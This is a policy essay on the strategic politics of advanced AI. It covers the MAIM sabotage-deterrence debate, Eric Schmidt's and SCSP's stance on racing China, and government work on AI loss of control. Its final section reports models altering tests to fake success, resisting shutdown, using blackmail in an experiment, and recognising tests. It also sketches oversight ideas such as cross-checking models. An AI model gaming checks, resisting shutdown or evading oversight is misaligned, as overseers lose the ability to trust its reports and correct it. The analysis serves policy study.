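Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will deter one another by threatening sabotage, and they recommend that governments preserve this arrangement and make it more stable. They even say that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote more cautiously that "we may soon enter" such a dynamic. The cautious version seems closer to the truth. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, there are no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress today.

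Oscar Delaney tested the prediction in an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He gives a roughly 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

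Delaney puts the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more at 25 percent. By his definitions, however, the first two premises are enough for a six-month delay, and together they have a probability of 42 percent. The difference of 17 percentage points consists of cases in which China attacks successfully and the United States refuses to back down, which are the cases most likely to lead to a wider war.

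The recommendation depends on measures that would make such a confrontation less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues and their supporters propose that governments:

- agree on an escalation ladder, so that each side can tell a warning from the start of a war
- discuss red lines, the activities that would provoke sabotage, and revise them as the technology changes
- build data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people
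- avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation
- verify where advanced chips are and let inspectors into data centers, with AI doing some of the inspection

Some of these measures require a country to deliberately stay vulnerable. Delaney adds that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals who can see into a project and hack it have less reason to bomb it. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals. But weak security also helps the criminals and terrorists whom nonproliferation is supposed to stop.

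A person could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation. Delaney suggests comparing the value of a future the United States shares with China against one it dominates, and the chance of learning to control superintelligence in each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared future is worth 70 points, an American-led one 100, and one in which control is lost 0. If the chance of control is 80 percent after a joint slowdown and 50 percent after a race, the slowdown is worth 56 points on average and the race 50. If MAIM produced the slowdown but risked a war that left nothing of value, it would still be better than the race as long as the chance of that war was below about 11 percent.

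### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks or may lack them.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A judgment that a rival's AI project has become too dangerous |
| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming in time to respond | Developers may conceal their progress, and outsiders may misjudge a system they know about |
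| Certainty of effect | Retaliation would almost certainly do devastating damage | Sabotage might fail, or only delay the project |
| What survives to retaliate | Enough weapons survive a first strike to answer it | Unclear, because nobody knows what advanced AI could disable |

On the last point, the defender replied that MAIM is about sabotaging AI projects, not attacks by AI, and that a country whose project has been sabotaged can still sabotage its rival's. That is true while both projects are unfinished, but a country that had superintelligence might be able to block any attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a country that can reach superintelligence before its rival strikes in effect has a veto over the rival's threat.

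In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject the comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD) as a test of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). (Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers, the publication that carried their reply.) They say MAIM doesn't need a secure retaliatory force because it relies on preemption, as in the American effort against Iran's nuclear program. They say it doesn't need attribution either, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would do it. They add that MAD has lasted even though real conditions strained its assumptions, and that MAIM has to last only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

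Attribution matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. They want a government to use early sabotage to communicate its growing alarm, but this cannot work if the victim thinks the failure was an accident or blames someone else.

Mazarr, a RAND researcher, agrees that MAIM is preemptive and considers this its main fault. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy.

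### Where to draw the line

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. A country could use a tactic that strategists call salami slicing, approaching superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a red line, the intelligence recursion. They think disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation on its own. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja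 add that talks could make a vague line clearer over time, and if talks failed, the first acts of sabotage would show that someone had crossed it.

MIRI thinks a recursion comes too late to serve as a red line, because models might move from ordinary programming to designing their successors, and then to a decisive advantage, before a rival could identify the change and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, not days or weeks. They add that inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines if that time proved shorter.

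The answer on recursion is weaker than the answer on ambiguity. Companies already use AI to help write the code for new models, and the human share of the work can shrink gradually, with no single day on which research becomes fully autonomous. From outside, a data center full of automated researchers may also look much like one that serves customers.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Outsiders can see factories and buildings more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers, and the largest American companies would already be over the line.

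### Finding a project and stopping it

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with what governments can do alone. They say intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and security at most AI companies is lax. Spying can therefore tell a state when to make the threat before it has inspections, but only while companies remain easy to spy on.

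Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could also spread training across many sites, build data centers underground, or rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier AI still depends on enormous, hot buildings and fragile chip supply chains. They argue that protecting these would take so much time and money that a developer who tried would fall behind.

Even successful attacks may not delay a project for long. Suppose a country doubles its computing capacity every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips kept arriving on schedule, the country would be about ten months behind its original plan one year after the attack and about four months behind after two years. An attacker who wanted a longer delay would have to keep attacking or stop the new chips from arriving. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly sabotaged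 each other's projects, which slowed both countries without stopping either.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default. It argues that each side needs enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them, both of which governments could increase. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became resistant to hacking, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, with no intermediate options for escalation.

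### Whether the threat would deter anyone

RAND published the first of these critiques, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on March 13, 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that even a believable threat might fail, because a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. The threatened state might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

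Suppose a country gains 100 points if it reaches superintelligence, loses 5 points in wasted money if sabotage stops it, and gets zero if it holds back. Racing then makes sense unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 95 percent. If the attacker also destroyed things unrelated to AI, so that failure meant losing 100 points, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to shift from threatening the project toward threatening the whole country, which makes deterrence stronger but any failure of deterrence much worse.

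Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would race regardless of the consequences, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even then. Sabotage aimed at the riskiest methods could push the rival toward safer ones, and defending against it would take money away from research. A rival that refused talks and fortified its data centers would also reveal its intentions. But these gains come from disrupting a race that deterrence has failed to prevent, and the last would probably leave both countries closer to war.

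A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same policy to show that ambiguous threats work. But if the policy has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also keep them from attacking AI data centers, in which case MAIM would do much less to deter the United States.

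Rehman and colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defense with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change. They point out that norms changed for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until norms change again, a government that attacked first would have trouble convincing others that a company's training run had forced it to act.

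Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke an attack whether or not any country had adopted MAIM, and a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might turn to war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' work. They think agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce these dangers. The reply is persuasive about the ladders and inspections, which would help under almost any policy, but less so about the threats of sabotage, because a government that adopts MAIM has to prepare attacks in peacetime and its rival may discover the preparations.

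### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr answered in 2026 with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make American society better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He concedes that the promises alone would not be enough because the two governments trust each other so little.

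He still objected to MAIM. He repeated the RAND commentary's warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The sabotage Hendrycks and Khoja propose would involve far fewer targets, because it is meant to stop a handful of frontier projects rather than a country's whole AI industry.

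The larger disagreement is about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps over a long period, with uneven progress across fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. He thinks Chinese officials also see the competition as gradual. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and argue that states cannot stake their security on AI companies being wrong about this.

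The two sides therefore give opposite advice about data centers. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them so that nobody could gain by striking first, and Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race with heavily fortified data centers would invite panic. China would have years to respond to such fortification if AI progress is gradual, but if AI that improves itself could settle the contest in months, Beijing might see the construction period as its last chance to act.

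## Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project, from competition to deterrence

Eric Schmidt helped propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025, four years after he chaired a federal commission that told Americans they must win the AI competition with China. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, sees an excellent case for calling him the most influential American foreign policy thinker of the early 21st century. Schmidt's own statements show less of a break with racing than the move from the commission to MAIM suggests. Two months before he argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, the think tank he chairs called for several such projects.

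### What SCSP asked the government to build

Schmidt cofounded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021. Fortune (2025) describes him as its chair and major funder, and SCSP is a subsidiary of an organization named for Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. He therefore has far more power over SCSP than RAND's donors have over RAND. But SCSP has its own staff and publishes under its own name, so its proposals are not necessarily his.

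SCSP sees itself as continuing the commission's work, according to SCSP's *Cover Letter from the CEO*. In 2023 and 2024 it published action plans for computing, networks and energy, a report on generative AI, and a broad blueprint for US technology strategy. In January 2025 it gave the incoming Trump administration a set of memos, and SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) is the one that deals with racing. SCSP wanted the government to:

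- build a world-class AGI cluster on a military base in the Washington area, under a general officer and the president's AI czar
- set up a six-month steering committee of scientists and technologists, modeled on the 1940 committee that helped start work on radar and the atomic bomb
- give the vice president's office a small team to plan for technology competition
- create funds for a series of "Manhattan-like programs" and a national bank to invest in AGI infrastructure
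- have the National Security Council prepare an "AGI attack framework"

SCSP's proposal was much more specific than the USCC's recommendation of two months earlier, which named no agency to run its program. SCSP also wanted several programs at once, so that the failure of one approach would not end the whole effort. It thought the country could support several because AGI "is not a pure hardware game." That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which compares the United States and China partly by their chips, data centers and electricity. Three months after the memo, Schmidt told Congress that companies were planning data centers of 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten average nuclear plants.

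SCSP used a scale that divides AGI into levels, so its forecast that "the next level of AGI" would arrive within the year is less dramatic than it sounds. It said that the "virtuoso" levels had not yet arrived.

SCSP's evidence about China is mixed. It named two Chinese programs that openly aimed to achieve AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and noted that the United States had no national program with AGI in its name. However, two research institutes do not amount to a crash program. SCSP's evidence about energy is stronger, since China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, twice as much as the United States. But private investment in AI was almost nine times as large in the United States as in China in 2023.

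The attack framework is the closest SCSP came to deterrence by sabotage. It would give the president options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that another country had turned into weapons against the United States. Under MAIM, sabotage would come earlier, when a rival's project threatened to give that country dominance, and MAIM assumes that China would do the same to American projects. SCSP listed sabotage among the threats that cybersecurity standards should guard against, but it did not ask whether an American bid for dominance might provoke it. It also did not propose a crisis channel with Beijing. It called for international cooperation on AGI security, including shared information and common standards, but alongside strict export controls and a campaign to keep AGI from spreading, much as governments try to do with chemical and biological weapons.

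The dangers SCSP listed in the memo come from rivals, thieves and open models that an enemy could turn into weapons. The memo has little about losing control of an American system. SCSP proposed mandatory cybersecurity standards, which would constrain AGI developers, but in a companion memo, *AI Governance* (2025), it asked the new administration to streamline regulation and remove "bureaucratic barriers to innovation."

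Anyone who accepts the logic of MAIM should find SCSP's plan alarming. SCSP promised that it would "secure dominance for the next century," the sort of aim that Schmidt and his co-authors soon said would invite sabotage. They also wanted governments to keep data centers away from cities and military bases, while SCSP wanted to put its cluster on a base near the capital.

### What Schmidt has said

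Schmidt plainly advocated American dominance during the commission era. In *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, Vanian (2020) reports that Schmidt was worried in September 2020 about the kind of state China was building with AI, and quotes him as wanting American companies to "be the ones that dominate us globally." His commission nevertheless favored regular talks with Beijing, so dialogue was part of his program from the start.

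Schmidt's book with Henry Kissinger and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, *Genesis*, came out in November 2024. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, read it and heard Schmidt present it at the Library of Congress. Guthrie summed up Schmidt's message as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI," according to the transcript in the committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). Guthrie was looking for a mission for his committee and may have heard what he wanted to hear. His summary is also poor evidence of what Kissinger and Mundie thought. But it fits what Schmidt himself told the committee on April 9, 2025.

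That testimony came about a month after the MAIM paper, in which Schmidt and his co-authors opposed a government-backed push for AGI (Fortune, 2025). He told the committee that some people expected human-level AI within three or four years and that the industry thought superintelligence could follow within a decade. "It is crucial that America get there first," he said. He was more worried about China reaching superintelligence first than about Taiwan. He praised Congress for restricting China's access to chips and asked for more energy, more skilled immigration and light regulation.

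Schmidt's prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), has the same message ("We are in a race, and we must win") but includes more about risk. He wanted channels with China to deal with shared dangers such as AI-enabled bioterrorism and accidental escalation. He also wanted humans to stay in control of AI, particularly of lethal systems, and was open to regulation based on liability in extreme cases.

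One passage is hard to reconcile with the paper Schmidt had just published. He wrote that "the real magic" would come when AI systems could train themselves on data they had generated, and he expected them to write code and improve it "without human intervention." Self-training in mathematics or coding is a large step toward the fully automated AI research that the MAIM paper warned about, though it falls short of it. Schmidt presented self-training to Congress as a benefit and did not mention that China might attack to stop it.

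In August 2025, Schmidt and Selina Xu published a *New York Times* essay urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. In the passages that Programmable Mutter quotes, they write that it is "uncertain how soon artificial general intelligence can be achieved." They also worry that the United States will fall behind China, which they think cares less about surpassing humans and more about using existing AI.

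In 2026 Schmidt talked mostly about how much China had caught up. In May he spoke at the AI+ Expo, SCSP's technology fair in Washington. SCSP (2026) still listed him as its chair. According to a transcript in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, a post on the blog Meaning in History, which is hostile to him, he said he had been "strongly in favor" of limiting China's chips but that the policy was "largely beginning to not work." The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that he placed "within striking range" of the best American ones, though it ran on much weaker hardware. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, confirms that the remarks are genuine.

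By October Schmidt was gloomier, telling a Norwegian podcast that if China was six months behind, "we are already losing," because Chinese companies give their products away, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya (*Google'ın eski CEO'sundan yapay zeka uyarısı*). On October 22 he told a San Francisco audience that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy, according to China Daily (*谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型*, 2026). He called for dialogue and cooperation, and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models.

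The table compares his answers to four questions. A dash means that he did not take up the question in the remarks described here.

| Date | How near is AGI? | Should the US race? | How to treat China | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021, commission | — | Yes, America must win | As an authoritarian rival, with regular talks | — |
| Late 2024, *Genesis* talk, as Guthrie recalled it | — | Yes, to win the "war for AI" | As the opponent | — |
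| March 2025, MAIM paper | Close enough to plan for superintelligence | Compete, but make no bid for a monopoly | Deter it with threats of sabotage and seek inspections | A reason to stop a project |
| April 2025, testimony | Perhaps 3–4 years | Yes, "we must win" | Compete hard and keep channels open | Keep humans in control |
| August 2025, essay | Uncertain | Put existing AI to use faster | As a rival that may be better at using AI | — |
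| May–October 2026 | — | Compete, though a six-month lead may not be enough | As a competitor but not an enemy | Chinese open models are "largely uncontrolled" |

In the last entry, Schmidt was complaining that nobody could govern who used the models, not that the models would escape their users' control. He touched on human control of AI in a March 2026 podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post, when he said that AI programming systems "need to be controlled by humans at the moment." He gave this as a reason why the best programmers would become more valuable.

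### A change of mind or a change of method

Farrell thinks the change is real. He describes a "New Washington Consensus," which he credits largely to Schmidt, made up of four claims: competition with China is everything, AGI is close, whoever gets it first is likely to win, and America's great advantage is its hold over advanced chips. In Farrell's view, the August essay suggests that Schmidt is coming to see the bet on AGI as a bad one, and much of the rationale for the consensus depends on that bet.

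Schmidt's position has changed most on timing, but even this shift is smaller than it looks. In an April 2025 talk he expected AGI "within three to five years" (Fortune, 2025), and four months later he would not say when it might come. Many others in the industry also cooled on AGI that summer, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called it "not a super-useful term." Schmidt had already conceded in his written testimony in April that the date was hard to predict, and he was still discussing how to achieve superintelligence in July (Smith, 2025).

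He has also lost confidence in chip controls, though perhaps only in their enforcement. In October he alleged that Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through smuggling and theft, so he could well want stricter controls. His remark that the United States is already losing weakens the third claim more, since it implies that having the best model is not enough to win. But he seems to have been talking about markets for today's AI, and a cheap chatbot's success in developing countries is weak evidence of how superintelligence would affect the balance of power.

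Schmidt has held to Farrell's first claim throughout. The August essay opposes an obsession with AGI partly because that obsession could help China win. The essay therefore amounts to advice on how to compete, much like the argument that the country that adopts AI fastest will gain the most.

The order of events also suggests that Schmidt had not turned against racing. A month after co-writing the MAIM paper, he told Congress that America had to reach superintelligence first. He more likely wanted the United States to stay ahead without announcing a bid for monopoly that might provoke an attack. He and his co-authors came close to saying this in TIME, where they described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and called for the United States to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They wanted Washington to warn that it would retaliate against a rival's destabilizing AI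 project. An American reader could take this as a strategy to hold China back, even though the paper discusses mutual restraint.

Schmidt's co-author Alexandr Wang also promoted competition. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War," according to Transformer. In April he testified beside Schmidt and gave Congress four themes for AI policy, the first of which was "dominate."

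The October 2026 remarks are the best evidence that Schmidt's position really changed, because a competition that is not zero-sum does not need a winner. But China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the quotation, and its report is only a few sentences long. According to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025), Schmidt had also discussed cooperation before a Chinese audience in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That was after his testimony about a race America must win and before his essay about falling behind China. His audience may explain the differences in tone about as well as the date does.

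Schmidt's account of the gap between the United States and China is another reason to be cautious about treating his statements as a record of steadily changing beliefs. In May 2026 he recalled saying a year earlier that China was one to two years behind. But in April 2025 he told Congress that China was "very close behind us" and that DeepSeek was on par with some of the top models.

SCSP's January 2025 memo is harder to fit into either reading. Schmidt chaired the organization when it asked for Manhattan-like programs, and he was presumably already working on the MAIM paper, which opposed one. He may have seen no conflict, since SCSP wanted several programs and the paper objected to a single drive for control of superintelligence. Or he may have let his staff argue for something he didn't believe. In either case, the memo should be read as SCSP's position rather than as a stage in his own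 thinking.

Some proposals have stayed in place through these changes. In 2021 the commission asked for a technology council in the White House, ideally led by the vice president. SCSP's memo includes a smaller version, and Schmidt asked for the council again in his testimony, complaining that it still did not exist. He has also consistently wanted heavy investment in computing and energy, which would help the United States whether or not it is in a race.

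### Schmidt's financial interests

Schmidt invests in the industries he gives advice about. Dünya identifies him as an investor in Anthropic, whose revenue growth he cited in October 2026 as proof that AI is not a bubble. He said in his spoken testimony to the House committee that he was investing in fusion energy, and his written testimony asked the government to declare fusion a national priority, as SCSP had recommended. The fusion investment is a direct conflict of interest, even though he disclosed it.

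SCSP's expo also brings together sellers of AI infrastructure and people who want to attract it. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, gave a keynote there in 2025 and told Fortune he had come to talk to the leaders who decide where to invest. Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to AI labs and the US government, also had a commercial interest when he asked Congress to make "data dominance" a national priority.

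Critics draw different conclusions from such interests. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argues that technology executives used AGI to capture the public's attention and dropped the term when it got in the way of making money, and it counts Schmidt's August essay as an example. Meaning in History argues that his warnings about Chinese open models are a pretext for keeping AI proprietary and expensive. Such models do threaten his investment. Howard Yu, a business school professor quoted by Dünya, thinks many users don't need the most advanced AI, so cheaper Chinese systems could take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

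The second charge, that Schmidt aims to keep AI closed, doesn't fit everything he has said. In his April 2025 testimony he called Western leadership in open-source AI vital and asked for federal support for it. His objection in 2026 was that the most widely used open models might be Chinese.

Schmidt's investments give him a reason to want more energy, lighter regulation and fewer Chinese competitors, and he has asked for the first two whenever he has had Congress's attention. They explain less well why he turned against a Manhattan Project. An investor in private AI companies might oppose one because the government could take over their work, or support one because it would pay them billions of dollars.

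## Loss of control as a national security threat

In its January 2025 memo, SCSP said little about losing control of an American AI system. The State Department had already paid for a 247-page study of that danger, which Gladstone AI delivered in February 2024.

The concern began among AI researchers, who feared that a system might learn a different goal from the one its designers intended and keep pursuing it when people tried to correct it. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* describes how this concern reached the government. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing US officials in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found a receptive audience at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation,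 which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

The choice of bureau may have influenced the report. Gladstone compares the dangers of AI to those of weapons of mass destruction, and several of its proposed remedies resemble government controls on nuclear material.

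### Accidents, disobedience and resistance to shutdown

Many failures meet only the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the AI acts against its operators' intentions but they can still correct or stop it.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI and national security, gives examples of accidents with military systems. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Nobody intended these failures, but the Patriots were not pursuing a goal of their own, and engineers could look for the fault in the code.

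A deployed AI can also act against its instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task to make it look as if it had succeeded, even when users had told it not to change them. A user who noticed could discard the work and start again, so users were never at risk of losing control of the model.

An AI that resists shutdown is a more serious problem. CNAS reports that xAI's Grok 4 had a strong tendency to do this, and that leading models regularly used blackmail in the contrived experiment that Anthropic's Jack Clark described to Congress. A model that resists shutdown causes a loss of control only if it succeeds.

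The distinction between an unreliable system and one with the wrong goal affects what a government should do. Greater capability usually reduces an unreliable system's mistakes, but it may let a system with the wrong goal do more damage. For example, if a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, better sensors will make it more likely to hit them.

Testing may not reveal that an AI has learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran to the right. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had produced the same behavior. Newer models are also harder to test because they can often tell when they are being tested. On some tests of misalignment, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent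 of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model behaved worse.

### Gladstone's limits on computing power

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) define loss of control as a future AI becoming so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact." They blame competition among the labs for this risk, as Miles Brundage later did, and note that the labs say they could lose control of what they are building.

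Gladstone's most drastic proposal was that Congress ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit. According to TIME, Gladstone gave the example of a limit just above the level used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Developers would need a license to train models above a lower threshold. Gladstone also wanted the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

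Harris and colleagues explain the limit in terms of a "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best in existence. Their example is a regime in which training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions, which would give the government time to notice and respond. But the regulator would have to keep tightening the rules as algorithms improve. If a model takes 18 units of computing to train and a rogue developer can gather one unit a month, the developer needs 18 months. If better algorithms halve the computing required, the developer needs only nine, and the regulator has to halve what the developer can gather each month to restore the original delay. Gladstone conceded that this trend could eventually make limits on computing impractical.

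Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the cap without an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on open models would simply send their developers to Europe. A reader responding to Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* expected chip companies to ask how anyone knew how much computing made a model dangerous, and to demand to see such a model. Gladstone could not have shown them one in 2024, because its argument was about future systems. The government has not adopted the cap, as Allen predicted, and developers have moved far beyond GPT-4.

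The plan by Harris and colleagues also included less drastic measures: an observatory to track advanced AI, an agreed list of warning signs, and contingency plans for particular scenarios. These would be useful even to an official who rejected the cap, and later Washington reports have concentrated on similar ideas.

### Planning for an emergency

*Catalyzing Crisis*, published by CNAS in June 2024, classifies crises by how well governments can respond. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, while an existential event would overwhelm every state. The report advises national security officials to concentrate on catastrophes, which it considers less speculative and nearer, and not to "over-fixate on worst-case scenarios" at the expense of a technology the country needs.

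CNAS lists loss of control as just one of several technical problems, alongside weaknesses such as poor reliability in unfamiliar conditions. It considers these problems most likely to cause a catastrophe in combination. For instance, a trading system with a flawed objective would be more dangerous if its operators trusted it too much and it was tightly connected to other systems. This account directs officials to familiar areas of risk, but it could lead them to overlook a capable AI that causes trouble in a system nobody considered high-risk.

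CNAS also argues that an AI catastrophe is especially likely to start in China because the Communist Party is hurrying AI development, has a record of mishandling crises and censors news of accidents. It therefore wants Washington to plan for catastrophes abroad. An American lead in AI would not prevent a Chinese accident, so this argument supports resilience more than racing.

A month later, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats. Loss of control was one of its three scenarios. The paper borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing what form the next threat will take.

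In July 2025, RAND, which had already warned of AI systems acting as independent "artificial entities," published a fuller study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025). It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition is broader than Gladstone's, because an AI can evade oversight for a while without escaping all human control.

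They found gaps at every stage of a response:

- **Detection.** Governments and companies do not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which signs to watch for. Most of the monitoring is done by the developers themselves.
- **Escalation.** No clear threshold says when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, particularly if an AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

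Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. They also recommend that developers rehearse their escalation procedures. Because none of these measures requires the United States to slow down, they are probably easier to adopt than Gladstone's cap, but they would start to help only after something had gone wrong.

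*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. An emergency plan drawn up after control is permanently lost would be useless, so Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in limiting what an AI could attack. This seriously qualifies the RAND approach, because a reporting system can help only if the AI can still be stopped.

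### The Pentagon, Congress and "imperfect alignment"

The Defense Department took a different view in its January 2026 AI strategy, which called for an "AI-first" force and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as quoted by CNAS. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its operators intend. The strategy does not define the word, but the department's AI glossary treats it as a measure of whether a model's behavior reflects human preferences or values.

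This is a clear statement of the case for racing, applied to military adoption. It may well be right about a model that only summarizes intelligence reports. It is harder to defend as a general rule, because the risk from a misaligned model grows with its ability and with the access operators give it. Models are more useful for planning operations when connected to command systems, and for cyber operations when connected to the open internet, so commanders will want to connect them more as they improve.

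CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. It worries most about two uses in which a failure might be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, where its operators could no longer shut it down. A model that helps build its successors could pass its own faults on to them. Military work could also make misalignment more likely, because enemies create situations the model wasn't trained for and soldiers need an AI that will deceive an adversary but never its own commander.

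It advises government agencies to run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators and see whether their safeguards catch it. Agencies should not punish developers whose models reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, since developers might respond by training models to hide those intentions. They should also buy models from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions will both miss only 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but the second may add nothing if they share a flaw.

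Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, helped fund both *Off Target* and RAND's work on AGI. Still, the paper is hard to dismiss as an argument for slowing down, because it accepts the Pentagon's urgency and supports the goal of a US win.

Congress had already acted on part of this agenda. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI policy, according to CNAS. It also requires intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. These provisions help the government judge the models it buys, but they don't govern what companies do with models they haven't sold.

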